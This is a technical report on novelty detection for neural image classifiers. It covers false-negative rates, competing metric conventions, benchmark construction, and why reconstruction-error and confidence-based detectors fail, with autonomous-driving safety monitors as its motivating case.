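# Novelty detection in neural classifiers: measuring and reducing false negatives on unseen inputs

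## What a novelty detector does and what a false negative is

Novelty detection is the task of recognising an input that belongs to none of the classes in a machine-learning model's training data. A neural classifier is a network that assigns every input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them is correct. A novelty detector runs beside the classifier and flags inputs that fit none of the classes, so that a person or a simpler system can take over. Its dangerous mistake is the false negative, a novel input that it treats as known.

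### Why the classifier has to be wrong

A classifier for handwritten digits shows the difficulty. For each image the network computes one score per digit, and a final step, usually a function called the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. With seven digits on the list and scores z₁ to z₇, the probability of digit k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₇)).

The seven probabilities always add up to one, with no share for "none of these", so the classifier always mislabels a letter as a digit. It can give that digit a high probability, because the formula depends only on the gaps between the scores. The leading digit receives a probability of about 0.995 if its score is 8 and the other six are 1, and the same probability if its score is −2 and the others are −9. An image that matches every digit badly can therefore be classified as a 4 with near certainty if it matches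 the other digits much worse.

Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, trained a small network on seven of the ten digits and then gave it 100 images of letters. The network assigned a probability above 0.99 to a single digit for 69 of them. The researchers work on the safety of driverless vehicles and used the digits as a stand-in for traffic scenes.

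*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example of the same problem. A network that labels every pixel of a street scene, trained on a dataset with no class for dogs, cannot correctly label a dog that crosses in front of the car. The paper adds that the softmax only normalises scores, and that the probabilities it produces are often too high. These problems arise because developers train the model as if every later input will come from the same distribution as the training data, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption.

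A classifier gives a wrong answer on every novel input, but it also misclassifies some ordinary images of classes on its list. Detecting those errors is a separate task from novelty detection.

### Score, threshold and decision

Most detectors compute a score s(x) for the input x, with higher values for inputs that look more novel, and compare it with a threshold τ fixed by the designer. The detector flags x if s(x) > τ and otherwise keeps the classifier's answer. Some scores are instead higher for familiar inputs, and the detector then flags inputs that score below the threshold. The same score can yield a cautious detector or a lax one, depending on the threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, recommend treating the score as the input to a separate decision about whether to discard the classifier's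 answer. They call the choice of threshold safety-critical because it determines how the detector will perform on new images.

The simplest score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. If that score is below a threshold, such as 0.99, the detector treats the input as novel. This rule flags a scrawl whose probability is spread over several digits, but it misses those 69 letters.

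Other detectors use a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to copy its input through a narrow passage. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the image into a short list of numbers. The layer that holds this list is the latent layer. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the list. One autoencoder that Rausch and colleagues trained has layers of 784, 50, 50, 50 and 784 units, where 784 is the number of pixels in a digit image of 28 by 28, so the decoder has 50 numbers from which to restore 784. The distance between the original and the rebuilt image is the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference over all pixels. Writing xᵢ for a pixel of the original and rᵢ for the same pixel of the rebuilt image,

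error(x) = ((x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + … + (x₇₈₄ − r₇₈₄)²) / 784.

Training adjusts the network until this error is small on known images. The detector relies on the error being large on everything else. A compression suited to digits should lose whatever is peculiar to a letter, so the letter should come back distorted and its error should exceed the threshold. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (Habib, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes the same expectation for a related type of network. Because the encoder was trained only on normal images, the latent layer should omit an unfamiliar object, and the decoder should be unable to restore it. But training does not force the error on novel images to be high, and a network that has become good at copying images in general may copy novel ones well too.

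### The four outcomes and the two error rates

With "novel" as the positive outcome, each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Detector flags the input | Detector passes the input |
|---|---|---|
| Input is novel | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Input is known | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

Each error rate divides the number of mistakes by the number of inputs on which that mistake was possible:

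false-negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The false-negative rate is the share of all novel inputs in the test that the detector passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all known inputs that it flags. When Rausch and colleagues used their digit classifier as a detector, with the 0.99 rule, it passed 69 of 100 letters and flagged 31, a false-negative rate of 69%. It also flagged 3 of 100 images of the seven digits it was trained on, a false-alarm rate of 3%. Merging the two groups would give 128 correct decisions out of 200, or 64% accuracy, which would not show that 69 of the 72 errors were false negatives, the dangerous kind.

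Neither rate depends on how common novel inputs are in use, but the share of flags that are false alarms does. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel and a detector has the two rates just given. Among a million inputs, it would catch 310 of the 1,000 novel ones, miss 690, and raise about 30,000 false alarms. Whoever handles the flags would find that roughly 99 in every 100 concerned ordinary inputs. Lowering the threshold would reduce the misses but add false alarms.

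### Two conventions for "positive"

This report counts "novel" as the positive class, but much of the literature counts "known" as positive. A false positive in those papers is a novel input that the detector accepts as known, which this report calls a false negative.

The figure most affected is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the well-known ODIN detector, defines it with known inputs as the positives. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of known inputs, and FPR95 is the share of novel inputs it also accepts. These "false positives" are missed novel inputs, so FPR95 defined this way is a false-negative rate, measured when 5% of known inputs raise a false alarm. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*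 (2022) defines all four counts (true and false positives and negatives) in the same way, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) shows that the convention is still in use.

Other papers use the opposite convention, in which a positive is an input the detector flags. In *Rainproof* (2022), which deals with text generators, the false positive rate is the share of known inputs that the detector flags. Ferreira and colleagues likewise count a rejected invalid input as a true positive. Their survey lists TPR@95TNR, the share of invalid inputs the detector catches when it accepts 95% of valid ones. Where "invalid" means novel, one minus this share equals the ODIN paper's FPR95.

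In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), Becktor, Schöller and colleagues found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation, so they gave each version its own subscript. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report the same mismatch and note that some papers never state which class they count as positive.

The two versions of FPR95 can give very different values for the same detector. For example, a detector might score 80% of novel inputs above every known input, and give the other 20% scores distributed exactly like those of known inputs. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, it misses 95% of that 20%, so its FPR95 in the ODIN sense is 19%. To catch 95% of novel inputs, it has to flag three quarters of that 20%, and therefore three quarters of known inputs too, so its FPR95 in the other sense is 75%.

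Other measures also change with the convention. Habib and colleagues tested a detector on 902 ordinary driving scenes and 957 scenes containing an object from a class held back from training. With "normal" as the positive class, one version of the detector reached a sensitivity of 0.98, because it accepted 886 of the 902 normal scenes. It also accepted 954 of the 957 novel scenes, which is a false-negative rate of 99.7% when "novel" is the positive class. Comparing two published rates therefore requires checking which inputs each denominator counts.

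### Neighbouring names for the task

Several research communities work on nearly the same problem under different names, which causes part of the confusion. Yang and colleagues distinguish these problems by what the detector must find and what else it must do. Anomaly detection flags inputs that depart from a predefined normal, either in appearance or in what they show, and treats all normal inputs as one group. Novelty detection flags inputs that belong to no training category and need not classify the rest. Open-set recognition flags the same inputs but must also classify the known ones correctly. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs from a distribution other than the training one, which for most researchers means inputs with new labels. It must also leave the classification of known inputs intact, but it covers a broader range of tasks and methods than open-set recognition.

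Authors do not follow this scheme strictly. Rausch and colleagues, for instance, treat novelty as the broader concept. They argue that, given diverse enough training data, every anomaly is a novelty, but a novelty need not be an anomaly. They therefore consider novelty detection safer than anomaly detection and prefer it.

### The detector inside a safety-critical system

A detector's flag is useful only if it triggers a response. The Clausthal group designed its detector for a monitoring architecture called the dependability cage, which places two monitors around the software of an autonomous vehicle.

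The qualitative monitor determines which actions would be correct and safe in the current situation, assuming the specification covers it, and compares them with the vehicle's actual output. The quantitative monitor determines in real time whether development and testing already covered the situation. The novelty detector is part of this second monitor. If either monitor finds a problem, a component called the fail-operational reaction has to bring the vehicle into a state of acceptable risk, for example by reducing its functions in stages. The system also records the sensor data so that engineers can find the fault and extend the training set.

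Rausch and colleagues treat false negatives as more serious than false alarms because a missed novelty leaves the vehicle operating, without reacting, in an environment its perception system was not trained on. The design of the cage gives two more reasons. The qualitative monitor offers little protection against a missed novelty, because its check assumes that the situation is within the specification. And recording starts only when a monitor finds a problem, so a case that both monitors miss is also left out of the next round of training. A false alarm, by contrast, causes a needless reaction and some superfluous data.

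That ranking is plausible as long as the reaction to a false alarm is itself safe. Ferreira and colleagues note that complex systems relying on vision have two default reactions: handing control back to a human driver, which can be hazardous when there is little time, and emergency braking, which may not be safe on a highway. They also require a monitor to keep the system available, and frequent false alarms reduce availability.

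The group's later design aims for a gentler reaction. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, rename the quantitative monitor the Anomaly Monitor and connect it to a switch. When the monitor flags a scene, the vehicle is to change over from neural perception to a rule-based method that groups laser-scanner points into clusters and classifies them by size and shape, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The group tried the monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot, with a person lying in the car's path. The monitor flagged the person, which triggered an emergency stop and a recording, and after retraining on the recorded data it no longer raised the flag. (A pedestrian on the ground still belongs to a known class, so "anomaly" here reaches further than "novel input" in the strict sense.)

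This was a qualitative demonstration without error rates, and it did not yet include the switch to the rule-based method. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023) describes an earlier delivery-vehicle project that left out the quantitative monitor because it was outside the project's focus. The group's ranking of errors relies on false alarms being harmless, but this is therefore still a design goal and has not yet been demonstrated on a vehicle.

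## Deciding what counts as novel and building the test set

A false-negative rate is the share of novel inputs that a detector fails to flag, so measuring it requires a definition of "novel". Researchers use three definitions. An input may count as novel if its class was absent from training, if it differs in any way from the training distribution, or if the classifier misclassifies it.

Much depends on which inputs count as novel. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs, and a detector runs alongside it on 300 test images.

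| Group | Images | Classifier wrong | Detector flags | Flagged images the classifier had wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Dogs in heavy snow, absent from training | 100 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Ordinary cats and dogs | 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If only the foxes are novel, the detector misses 10 of 100, a false-negative rate of 10%. If the snow scenes are novel too, it misses 80 of 200, or 40%. If the detector is meant to catch the classifier's 125 mistakes, it misses 19, or 15%. The false-alarm rates are 16%, 2% and 9% respectively, although the detector flags the same images in all three cases.

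### An unseen class

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue for this definition, the narrowest of the three. They say a deployed system should tolerate changes in the camera or in image compression but flag a change in what the image shows. Their examples include a species-identification app that should refer unknown species to an expert, and a self-driving car that encounters a type of vehicle with unfamiliar dynamics. They add that which differences matter depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object recogniser should still recognise the bed.

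The definition is also practical because whether an image is novel depends only on the list of classes, so the same test set works for any detector and remains valid after retraining. But the definition excludes the dogs in the snow and all ordinary mistakes on known classes.

The boundary between known and novel classes is less sharp than it looks, because classes nest inside one another. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If the network has learned to separate animals from vehicles, it is unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unusual animal.

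### Any departure from the training distribution

The broader definition of novelty includes unseen classes, bad weather, sensor faults and deliberate manipulation. The argument for it is that developers have evidence of reliability only for the kinds of input they trained and tested on, so a correct answer on any other kind may be luck. The quantitative monitor in the dependability cage relies on this reasoning.

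Nobody can say where the training distribution stops. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in steps. At the second step the classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still got more than 80% of the images right, so it is unclear whether those images should count as novel. The paper also cites a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test images are almost never weighted averages of the training images. Strictly, then, only the training images themselves are certain to be inside the training distribution.

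Most researchers decide whether an image is novel by its source. The test images that came with the training set count as known, and images from another dataset count as novel.

### An input the classifier gets wrong

Guérin and colleagues propose to drop the distribution altogether. They define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer, and they want the monitor to reject everything outside it. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. In their view the usual research task was only ever a stand-in for catching errors, and a poor one.

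To test the stand-in, they used three sets of known images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each with nine sets of supposedly abnormal images: three with unseen classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to fool a network. Testing each pairing on two network designs gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect detector by using the labels to flag every abnormal image and pass every normal one.

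Even this detector caught a median of less than 93% of classifier errors in the 18 scenarios with unseen classes, and it did worse on altered images and attacks. The errors it missed were all on normal test images.

The 93% should not be taken as a property of detectors, because it depends on the mix of images. With N novel inputs, K known inputs and a classifier that errs on a share e of the known ones, a perfect detector of unseen classes catches

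N / (N + eK)

of all errors. For e = 8% and equal numbers of each, that is 92.6%. If one input in 1,000 is novel, it is about 1%. So the gap that Guérin and colleagues point to would be far wider in ordinary use, where novel inputs are rare.

They also ran six real detectors through the 54 scenarios and scored each separately on finding abnormal images and on finding errors. The two rankings differed. A detector called Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the internal activations of the training images and flags whatever falls outside, was clearly the best at finding errors but had no clear lead at finding abnormal images.

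For a monitor whose purpose is to stop wrong outputs, this definition is free of the vagueness of the other two.

Defining novel inputs as the ones the classifier gets wrong also has drawbacks. The set of inputs to flag changes every time someone retrains the classifier, so results for two classifiers are hard to compare. The definition also groups together errors that need different fixes. If the classifier mislabels a dog, it needs more training pictures of dogs, but if it mislabels a fox because it has no fox class, it needs a new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky note that finding new classes still matters for systems that go on learning after deployment. The definition also counts an input as safe when the classifier guesses correctly by luck, as it might on a picture taken in a snowstorm.

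The first and third definitions overlap on unseen classes. The classifier is always wrong on inputs from an unseen class, so each one that a detector passes is a false negative under both definitions. A test with unseen classes therefore measures part of the wider problem, and it can be built before any network is trained.

Neither definition matches what most detectors compute. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that one family of detectors measures the classifier's uncertainty instead of novelty, and another measures distance in the network's internal features. A smudged digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 makes the classifier uncertain without being novel, while a novel symbol that closely resembles a 1 may cause no uncertainty. Li and colleagues say that the resulting errors are irreducible, and that larger models,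 more data or training on sample outliers do not remove the mismatch. If they are right, a test set needs both ambiguous images of known classes and novel images that resemble known classes, or it will overstate the detector's performance.

### Structural and semantic difference in the digit-and-letter set

Rausch and colleagues built their test around a related concern, that two street scenes can look almost the same but call for different actions. A car has to stop for pedestrians about to use a zebra crossing, but may drive on if the same pedestrians are standing elsewhere. These scenes differ semantically but have little structural difference. Conversely, nightfall changes the pixels in an image of a familiar road a great deal without changing the correct answer.

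Richter and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and found that it recognised images of letters as novel. When Rausch and colleagues repeated the experiment, the autoencoder flagged all 100 letters and passed all 100 digits. But they suspected that it was reacting to the letters' appearance, so they withheld three randomly chosen digits from training and tested on three groups.

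| Group | Images | Classes | Source | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known digits | 100 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | MNIST, handwritten | pass |
| Withheld digits | 100 | 2, 3, 5 | MNIST, handwritten | flag |
| Letters | 100 | A, B, C, D, F, G, H, I, J | notMNIST, unusual fonts | flag |

The letters come from another collection and from printed fonts, so a detector can flag them by their strokes and shading without recognizing which symbol they show. The withheld digits come from the same collection as the known ones, with the same handwriting, image size and preparation, so shape is almost the only difference between a 3 and an 8.

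The letters differ from the known digits in both class and structure. The set has no examples that differ only in structure, such as a 4 in a printed font, which a detector of unseen classes should accept as known. Without such examples, we cannot tell whether a detector that flags every letter would also flag every printed digit. Some letters are also ambiguous. For example, a capital I in a plain font is a vertical bar, as are many handwritten 1s.

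Results need to be reported separately for each group because a pooled miss rate can hide large differences between detectors. The naive detector missed 83 withheld digits and no letters, while the confidence detector missed 14 withheld digits and 69 letters. Both missed 83 of 200 inputs overall, so their pooled miss rates are the same, at 41.5%.

### Running a held-out-class test

The procedure generalises to any classifier that its developers can afford to retrain.

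1. Choose the classes to withhold before training anything.
2. Remove every image of those classes from the data that trains the classifier, trains the detector or sets the threshold.
3. Train both networks on what remains. Rausch and colleagues used 30,000 images of the seven known digits for training and 12,500 more to test the networks.
4. Draw the known test images from outside the training set. A network usually rebuilds images from its own training more accurately than fresh ones, so reusing them would make the false-alarm rate look too low.
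5. Draw images of the withheld classes, and add any other kind of novel input as a separate group.
6. Run the detector at a threshold fixed in advance and report each group on its own.
7. Repeat with other classes withheld.

Networks pretrained on a large image collection complicate the second step, since the collection may include the withheld classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked in *In or Out?* whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, helped more with withheld classes that also appear in it than with others. They found no substantial evidence that it did.

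A larger obstacle is the need to retrain. Testing an existing classifier without retraining it requires finding novel images elsewhere, usually in another dataset, and most of the known mistakes occur at this step.

### Novel images that contain known classes

ImageNet-1K, the standard large training set for image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, and it is hard to find photographs that show none of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common "novel" test sets by hand. They found a known class in 59.5% of the images from a subset of Places, a collection of scenes, 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of photographs of living things, and 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O. The rates were much lower for OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a set of plant photographs (2.5%).

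Some of this contamination comes from overlapping classes. For example, the Places subset has a class "hayfield", and "hay" is an ImageNet class. The rest comes from individual images that happen to contain an ImageNet object, such as a picture labeled "sky" with a plane in it.

The effect on a measured rate is easy to work out. Let p be the contaminated share of the test set, a the rate at which the detector flags contaminated images, and m its true false-negative rate on the clean ones. The measured false-negative rate is then

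p(1 − a) + (1 − p)m.

With p = 0.57, a good detector with a = 0.05 and m = 0.10 appears to miss 58% of novel images. A worse detector that fails to recognise the known objects, with a = 0.60 and m = 0.20, appears to miss only 31%, so it ranks above the good one.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show real cases of this. A vision transformer, a strong type of image network, was penalised for its confidence on a "novel" image because it correctly recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, while a weaker network was credited for failing to recognise anything. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the Species images it apparently missed contained a known object. Cleaning the Species sample lowered the measured false-negative rate, at 5% false alarms, by 25.6 percentage points for the confidence detector and by 33.2 for a detector based on feature distance.

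Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and the researchers inspected every image. Because the images are sorted by class, NINCO also exposes failures that an average can hide. The detector with the best average missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it took for bagels. A network trained with a fur seal class identified 92% of the fur seals, so it is possible to tell them apart. That check is worth repeating on other test sets, because Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that some benchmarks contain novel images that are practically undetectable, while others are trivial.

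Bitterwolf and colleagues also recommend adding very simple artificial images, such as the plain black or white frames a broken camera might produce. Several detectors that did well on photographs classified all of these artificial images as known.

### Datasets told apart by style

A clean test set can still be too easy. Ahmed and Courville built a deliberately simple detector for CIFAR-10 that models only the colour values of single pixels, so it cannot recognise objects. They scored it by average precision, which is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds. It scored between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of the five standard test sets, comparable to published methods. When they instead withheld one CIFAR-10 class at a time, its average score fell to 11.17%, close to the 10% expected from random flagging when one test image in ten is novel. High scores on those four sets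 are therefore no evidence that a detector responds to what an image shows.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to remove the stylistic clue. They took their novel images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, and discarded classes that overlap with known ones or that people cannot reliably tell apart from them, as with viola and violin. The set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. They criticise NINCO for drawing on other sources, which may introduce differences of style that a detector can exploit. However, they dropped everything filed under "organism" to avoid tangled labels, so ImageNet-OOD cannot test for the fur seals. The two sets complement each other, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both among its datasets.

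With the clue mostly removed, newer detectors were barely better than the plain confidence detector at finding new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also compared their set with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. At a similar visual distance from the training images, the newer detectors responded more to the change in style than to the new classes. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but lowered the image's rank under two detectors by nearly 40%.

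Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much the choice of benchmark alone can change a comparison of detectors. They surveyed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found that 87% used CIFAR-10 and 56% used MNIST. Using a scene classifier trained on Places365, they tested the same detectors on several definitions of "novel", including two that they drew up by hand for a project called FACETS. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that the detector rates a random novel image as more novel than a random known one, so 50% is chance.

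| What counts as novel | Confidence detector | Highest raw class score | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.79% | 99.02% | 99.81% |
| ImageNet, minus 32 classes shared with Places365 | 64.40% | 69.79% | 71.30% |
| FACETS T1: classes a person judged unlike the known scenes | 69.56% | 75.87% | 67.49% |

OODL, which feeds the classifier's internal features to a separate detector, ranks first on the house numbers and last on FACETS T1. Recalcati and colleagues made labels by hand because a scene classifier that calls an ImageNet picture of a bed a bedroom is hardly making a mistake, so they moved such classes from novel to known. They concede that some of these labels may reward the network's existing biases. OODL was also the only method whose decision rule was trained separately for each benchmark, which may explain part of its drop in rank.

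### A single split of the classes

Withholding classes from one dataset removes most of the stylistic difference, but the result then depends on which classes are withheld. Ahmed and Courville withheld each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn and retrained the classifier each time. Its accuracy on the remaining nine stayed between 95.6% and 97.1%. The confidence detector's average precision had a mean of 34.92%, but ranged from 14.13% when automobiles were withheld to 49.11% when deer were.

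The choice of novel class also affected the score when the classes were more alike. Among six kinds of spider, the same detector scored 29.24% when black widows were the novel class and 12.97% when *Argiope aurantia* was, which is below the 16.67% expected from random flagging. Ahmed and Courville point to photographic habits as one source of such differences. People tend to photograph ringneck snakes, which are small, in someone's hand, and race cars on race tracks, so a detector can single out either from its surroundings alone. Repeating the test over many splits makes it less likely that one such habit determines the result.

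Rausch and colleagues chose the digits 2, 3 and 5 at random, but they drew only once, so their false-negative rates come from one of the 120 ways to withhold three digits out of ten. Some of these splits may well be harder, for instance those that withhold the 4 and keep the 9. Each image has only 784 pixels, so retraining the networks for a few dozen other splits would have taken little compute.

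## Detectors based on reconstruction error or classifier confidence

The naive detector uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the confidence detector uses the classifier's highest probability. The networks already compute both numbers, and neither detector needs examples of novel inputs. On the digit-and-letter test, the two detectors failed on opposite groups of inputs, for reasons that apply well beyond digits.

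### Building the naive detector

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train an autoencoder on images of the known classes only.
2. Run every training image through the finished network and record its reconstruction error.
3. Sort these errors and take the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of them exceed, as the threshold τ.
4. In use, compute the error of each new image and flag the image if the error exceeds τ.

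In a training set of 30,000 images, 300 will have errors above the threshold. If new images of known classes produce the same spread of errors, the detector will flag about one in 100 of them, so the third step effectively sets the false-alarm rate. The procedure does not control the false-negative rate, which depends on how badly the network rebuilds novel images and cannot be estimated from the training errors.

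The use of reconstruction error to detect novelty dates from the 1990s. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, trained an autoencoder on the positive examples of a two-class problem. Their system, Hippo, classified a new example as positive if the autoencoder reconstructed it accurately and as negative otherwise. According to the summary in *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, a later paper on the same method, the autoencoder was more accurate on two of three real-world problems than an ordinary network trained on both classes, and equally accurate on the third.

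According to Rausch and colleagues, Japkowicz's group based the threshold on the largest error of any single training example, so one smudged image can raise the threshold for every later input. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, instead used a high percentile, which a few odd images barely change. They tested the detector on a robot that steered by camera. When the autoencoder flagged a scene as novel, the robot switched from its neural network to a slower, safe method of navigation, which also let it collect training data in the new place. In familiar surroundings, it travelled 50% faster than with the safe method alone. Richter and Roy concluded that such a robot could operate in any environment, including ones its training had not covered, but this holds only if the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar scenes badly.

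For their version, Rausch and colleagues gave the 784-50-50-50-784 autoencoder the sigmoid activation function, which squeezes each unit's output into the range from 0 to 1. They trained for 3,000 passes over the data, in batches of 1,024 images. Besides catching every letter and missing 83 of the 100 withheld digits, the detector raised no false alarms on the 100 known digits. (A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% has a 37% chance of raising none in 100 images, so this result is unremarkable.)

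### Building the confidence detector

The confidence detector needs only the classifier. Rausch and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to pick out local patterns such as edges. The network has three convolutional layers with 28, 64 and 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, two fully connected layers of 256 and 128 units, and seven outputs, one for each known digit.

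They also describe the detector's cut-off of 0.99 as a 99th percentile, but it is a fixed probability chosen without using a set of known images, so it has no target false-alarm rate. The two detectors had slightly different operating points, as the first row of the table shows.

| Images flagged, out of 100 | Naive detector | Confidence detector |
|---|---|---|
| Known digits (should be 0) | 0 | 3 |
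| Withheld digits (should be 100) | 17 | 86 |
| Letters (should be 100) | 100 | 31 |

Rausch and colleagues included the confidence detector as a lower bound for the autoencoders to beat. Its better result on withheld digits outweighs its three extra false alarms, but it is not a general solution because of the letters it missed.

### Opposite failures in a four-pixel example

A toy problem with four-pixel images reproduces the pattern. The pixels are listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. The two known classes are a bar in the left column, (b, 0, b, 0), and a bar in the right column, (0, b, 0, b), where the brightness b varies between 0.8 and 1.

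An autoencoder with a latent layer of two units can rebuild all these images perfectly. Its encoder averages each column,

c₁ = (x₁ + x₃) / 2 and c₂ = (x₂ + x₄) / 2,

and its decoder fills each column evenly, which gives (c₁, c₂, c₁, c₂). A classifier for the same images can add up the brightness in each column, with scores of 6(x₁ + x₃) for "left" and 6(x₂ + x₄) for "right", and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax.

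| Image | Pixels | Rebuilt image | Error | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bar (known) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | above 0.9999 |
| Both bars (novel) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Single dot (novel) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.998 |

The double bar is the sum of two known images, so the autoencoder copies it without error and the naive detector does not flag it. The confidence detector does flag it, because the classifier's two scores tie. The autoencoder can only fill whole columns, so it reconstructs the dot badly and the naive detector flags it. The confidence detector misses the dot because the image has brightness on the left and none on the right, and the classifier assigns "left" a probability above 0.99.

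The withheld digits probably behave like the double bar. A 3 consists of curves that also occur in 8s and 9s, and a latent layer of 50 units can combine those curves in ways that no training image did. The same mixture of parts raises the scores of several digits, which keeps any single probability below 0.99. A letter in an unusual font is more like the dot. The autoencoder has no parts for it, but the letter may still overlap one digit much more than the other six. Rausch and colleagues explain their results only by the size of the structural difference, so this stroke-based explanation is an inference from how the two scores work.

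### Why autoencoders can rebuild what they were not trained on

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove a general version of the double-bar result. They begin with principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data by keeping only the d directions in which they vary most. Let V be the matrix whose d columns are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The encoder turns an image x, written as a row of numbers, into xV, and the decoder multiplies the result by Vᵀ, the transpose of V. Now choose any row c of d numbers and form the point a = cVᵀ. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

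aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so the decoder returns a exactly, with zero error. The numbers in c can be as large as one likes. By starting at the outer edge of the training data and moving outward within the subspace, one can find a point that is arbitrarily far from every training example and still has zero error. The proof carries over to linear autoencoders, because at their optimum they learn the same subspace as PCA.

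Real training images usually lie slightly off the subspace and have a small positive reconstruction error. The distant point has a lower error, so any threshold that flags it also flags those images.

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many behave linearly over large ranges of input. The most common activation function, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes consider training points on the diagonal of a plane, each a multiple of (1, 1). A small ReLU autoencoder can copy all of them by storing their position along the diagonal, and it will also copy a point a thousand times farther out. More generally, no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network is a linear map there.

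They checked this on several artificial two-dimensional datasets, with 100 points per cluster or curve. One ReLU autoencoder, with layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, reconstructed inputs almost perfectly in a region well outside its training data. The error there was lower than in much of the area the training points occupied. When the data formed two separate clusters, a region of low error appeared between them. Sigmoid units did better far from the data because their output levels off for large inputs, but they also produced a band of low error between the two clusters.

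The second finding is the relevant one for the digit experiment. The naive detector's hidden layers are sigmoid, and its test images have the same range of pixel values as its training images, so extrapolation to distant points cannot explain the 83 misses. The withheld digits are more likely to lie among the known ones, where sigmoid networks also fail.

#### Digits that no one wrote

Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-unit latent layer on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. To look for failures, they took points across the two-dimensional latent space, decoded each into an image and measured how well the network rebuilt that image. One point far from the codes of the training digits produced a shape that resembled none of the three, with an error of 0.014. The lowest error of any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as large. A second such network,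 trained on 0s and 1s, rebuilt a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the real digits.

These results show that such images exist, but not how often a detector would encounter one. The researchers searched for them, and a network can easily reconstruct an image that its own decoder produced. A network with two latent units also reconstructs real digits poorly, so other images can easily have lower errors than the digits do. Bouman and Heskes add that the problem did not appear in every run. It depended on the choice of digits and the network's random starting values, and in some runs a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the data and returned after the next. Low error outside the training data was also sometimes harmless. One such region of the second network contained slanted 1s, which a detector should accept.

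They recommend running this search on any autoencoder before relying on it. A grid is enough for two latent units, and for larger latent layers they suggest using gradients to look for images that the network reconstructs too well. The search can expose a bad detector, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the detector is reliable, because the failures come and go during training.

#### Real digits and the width of the latent layer

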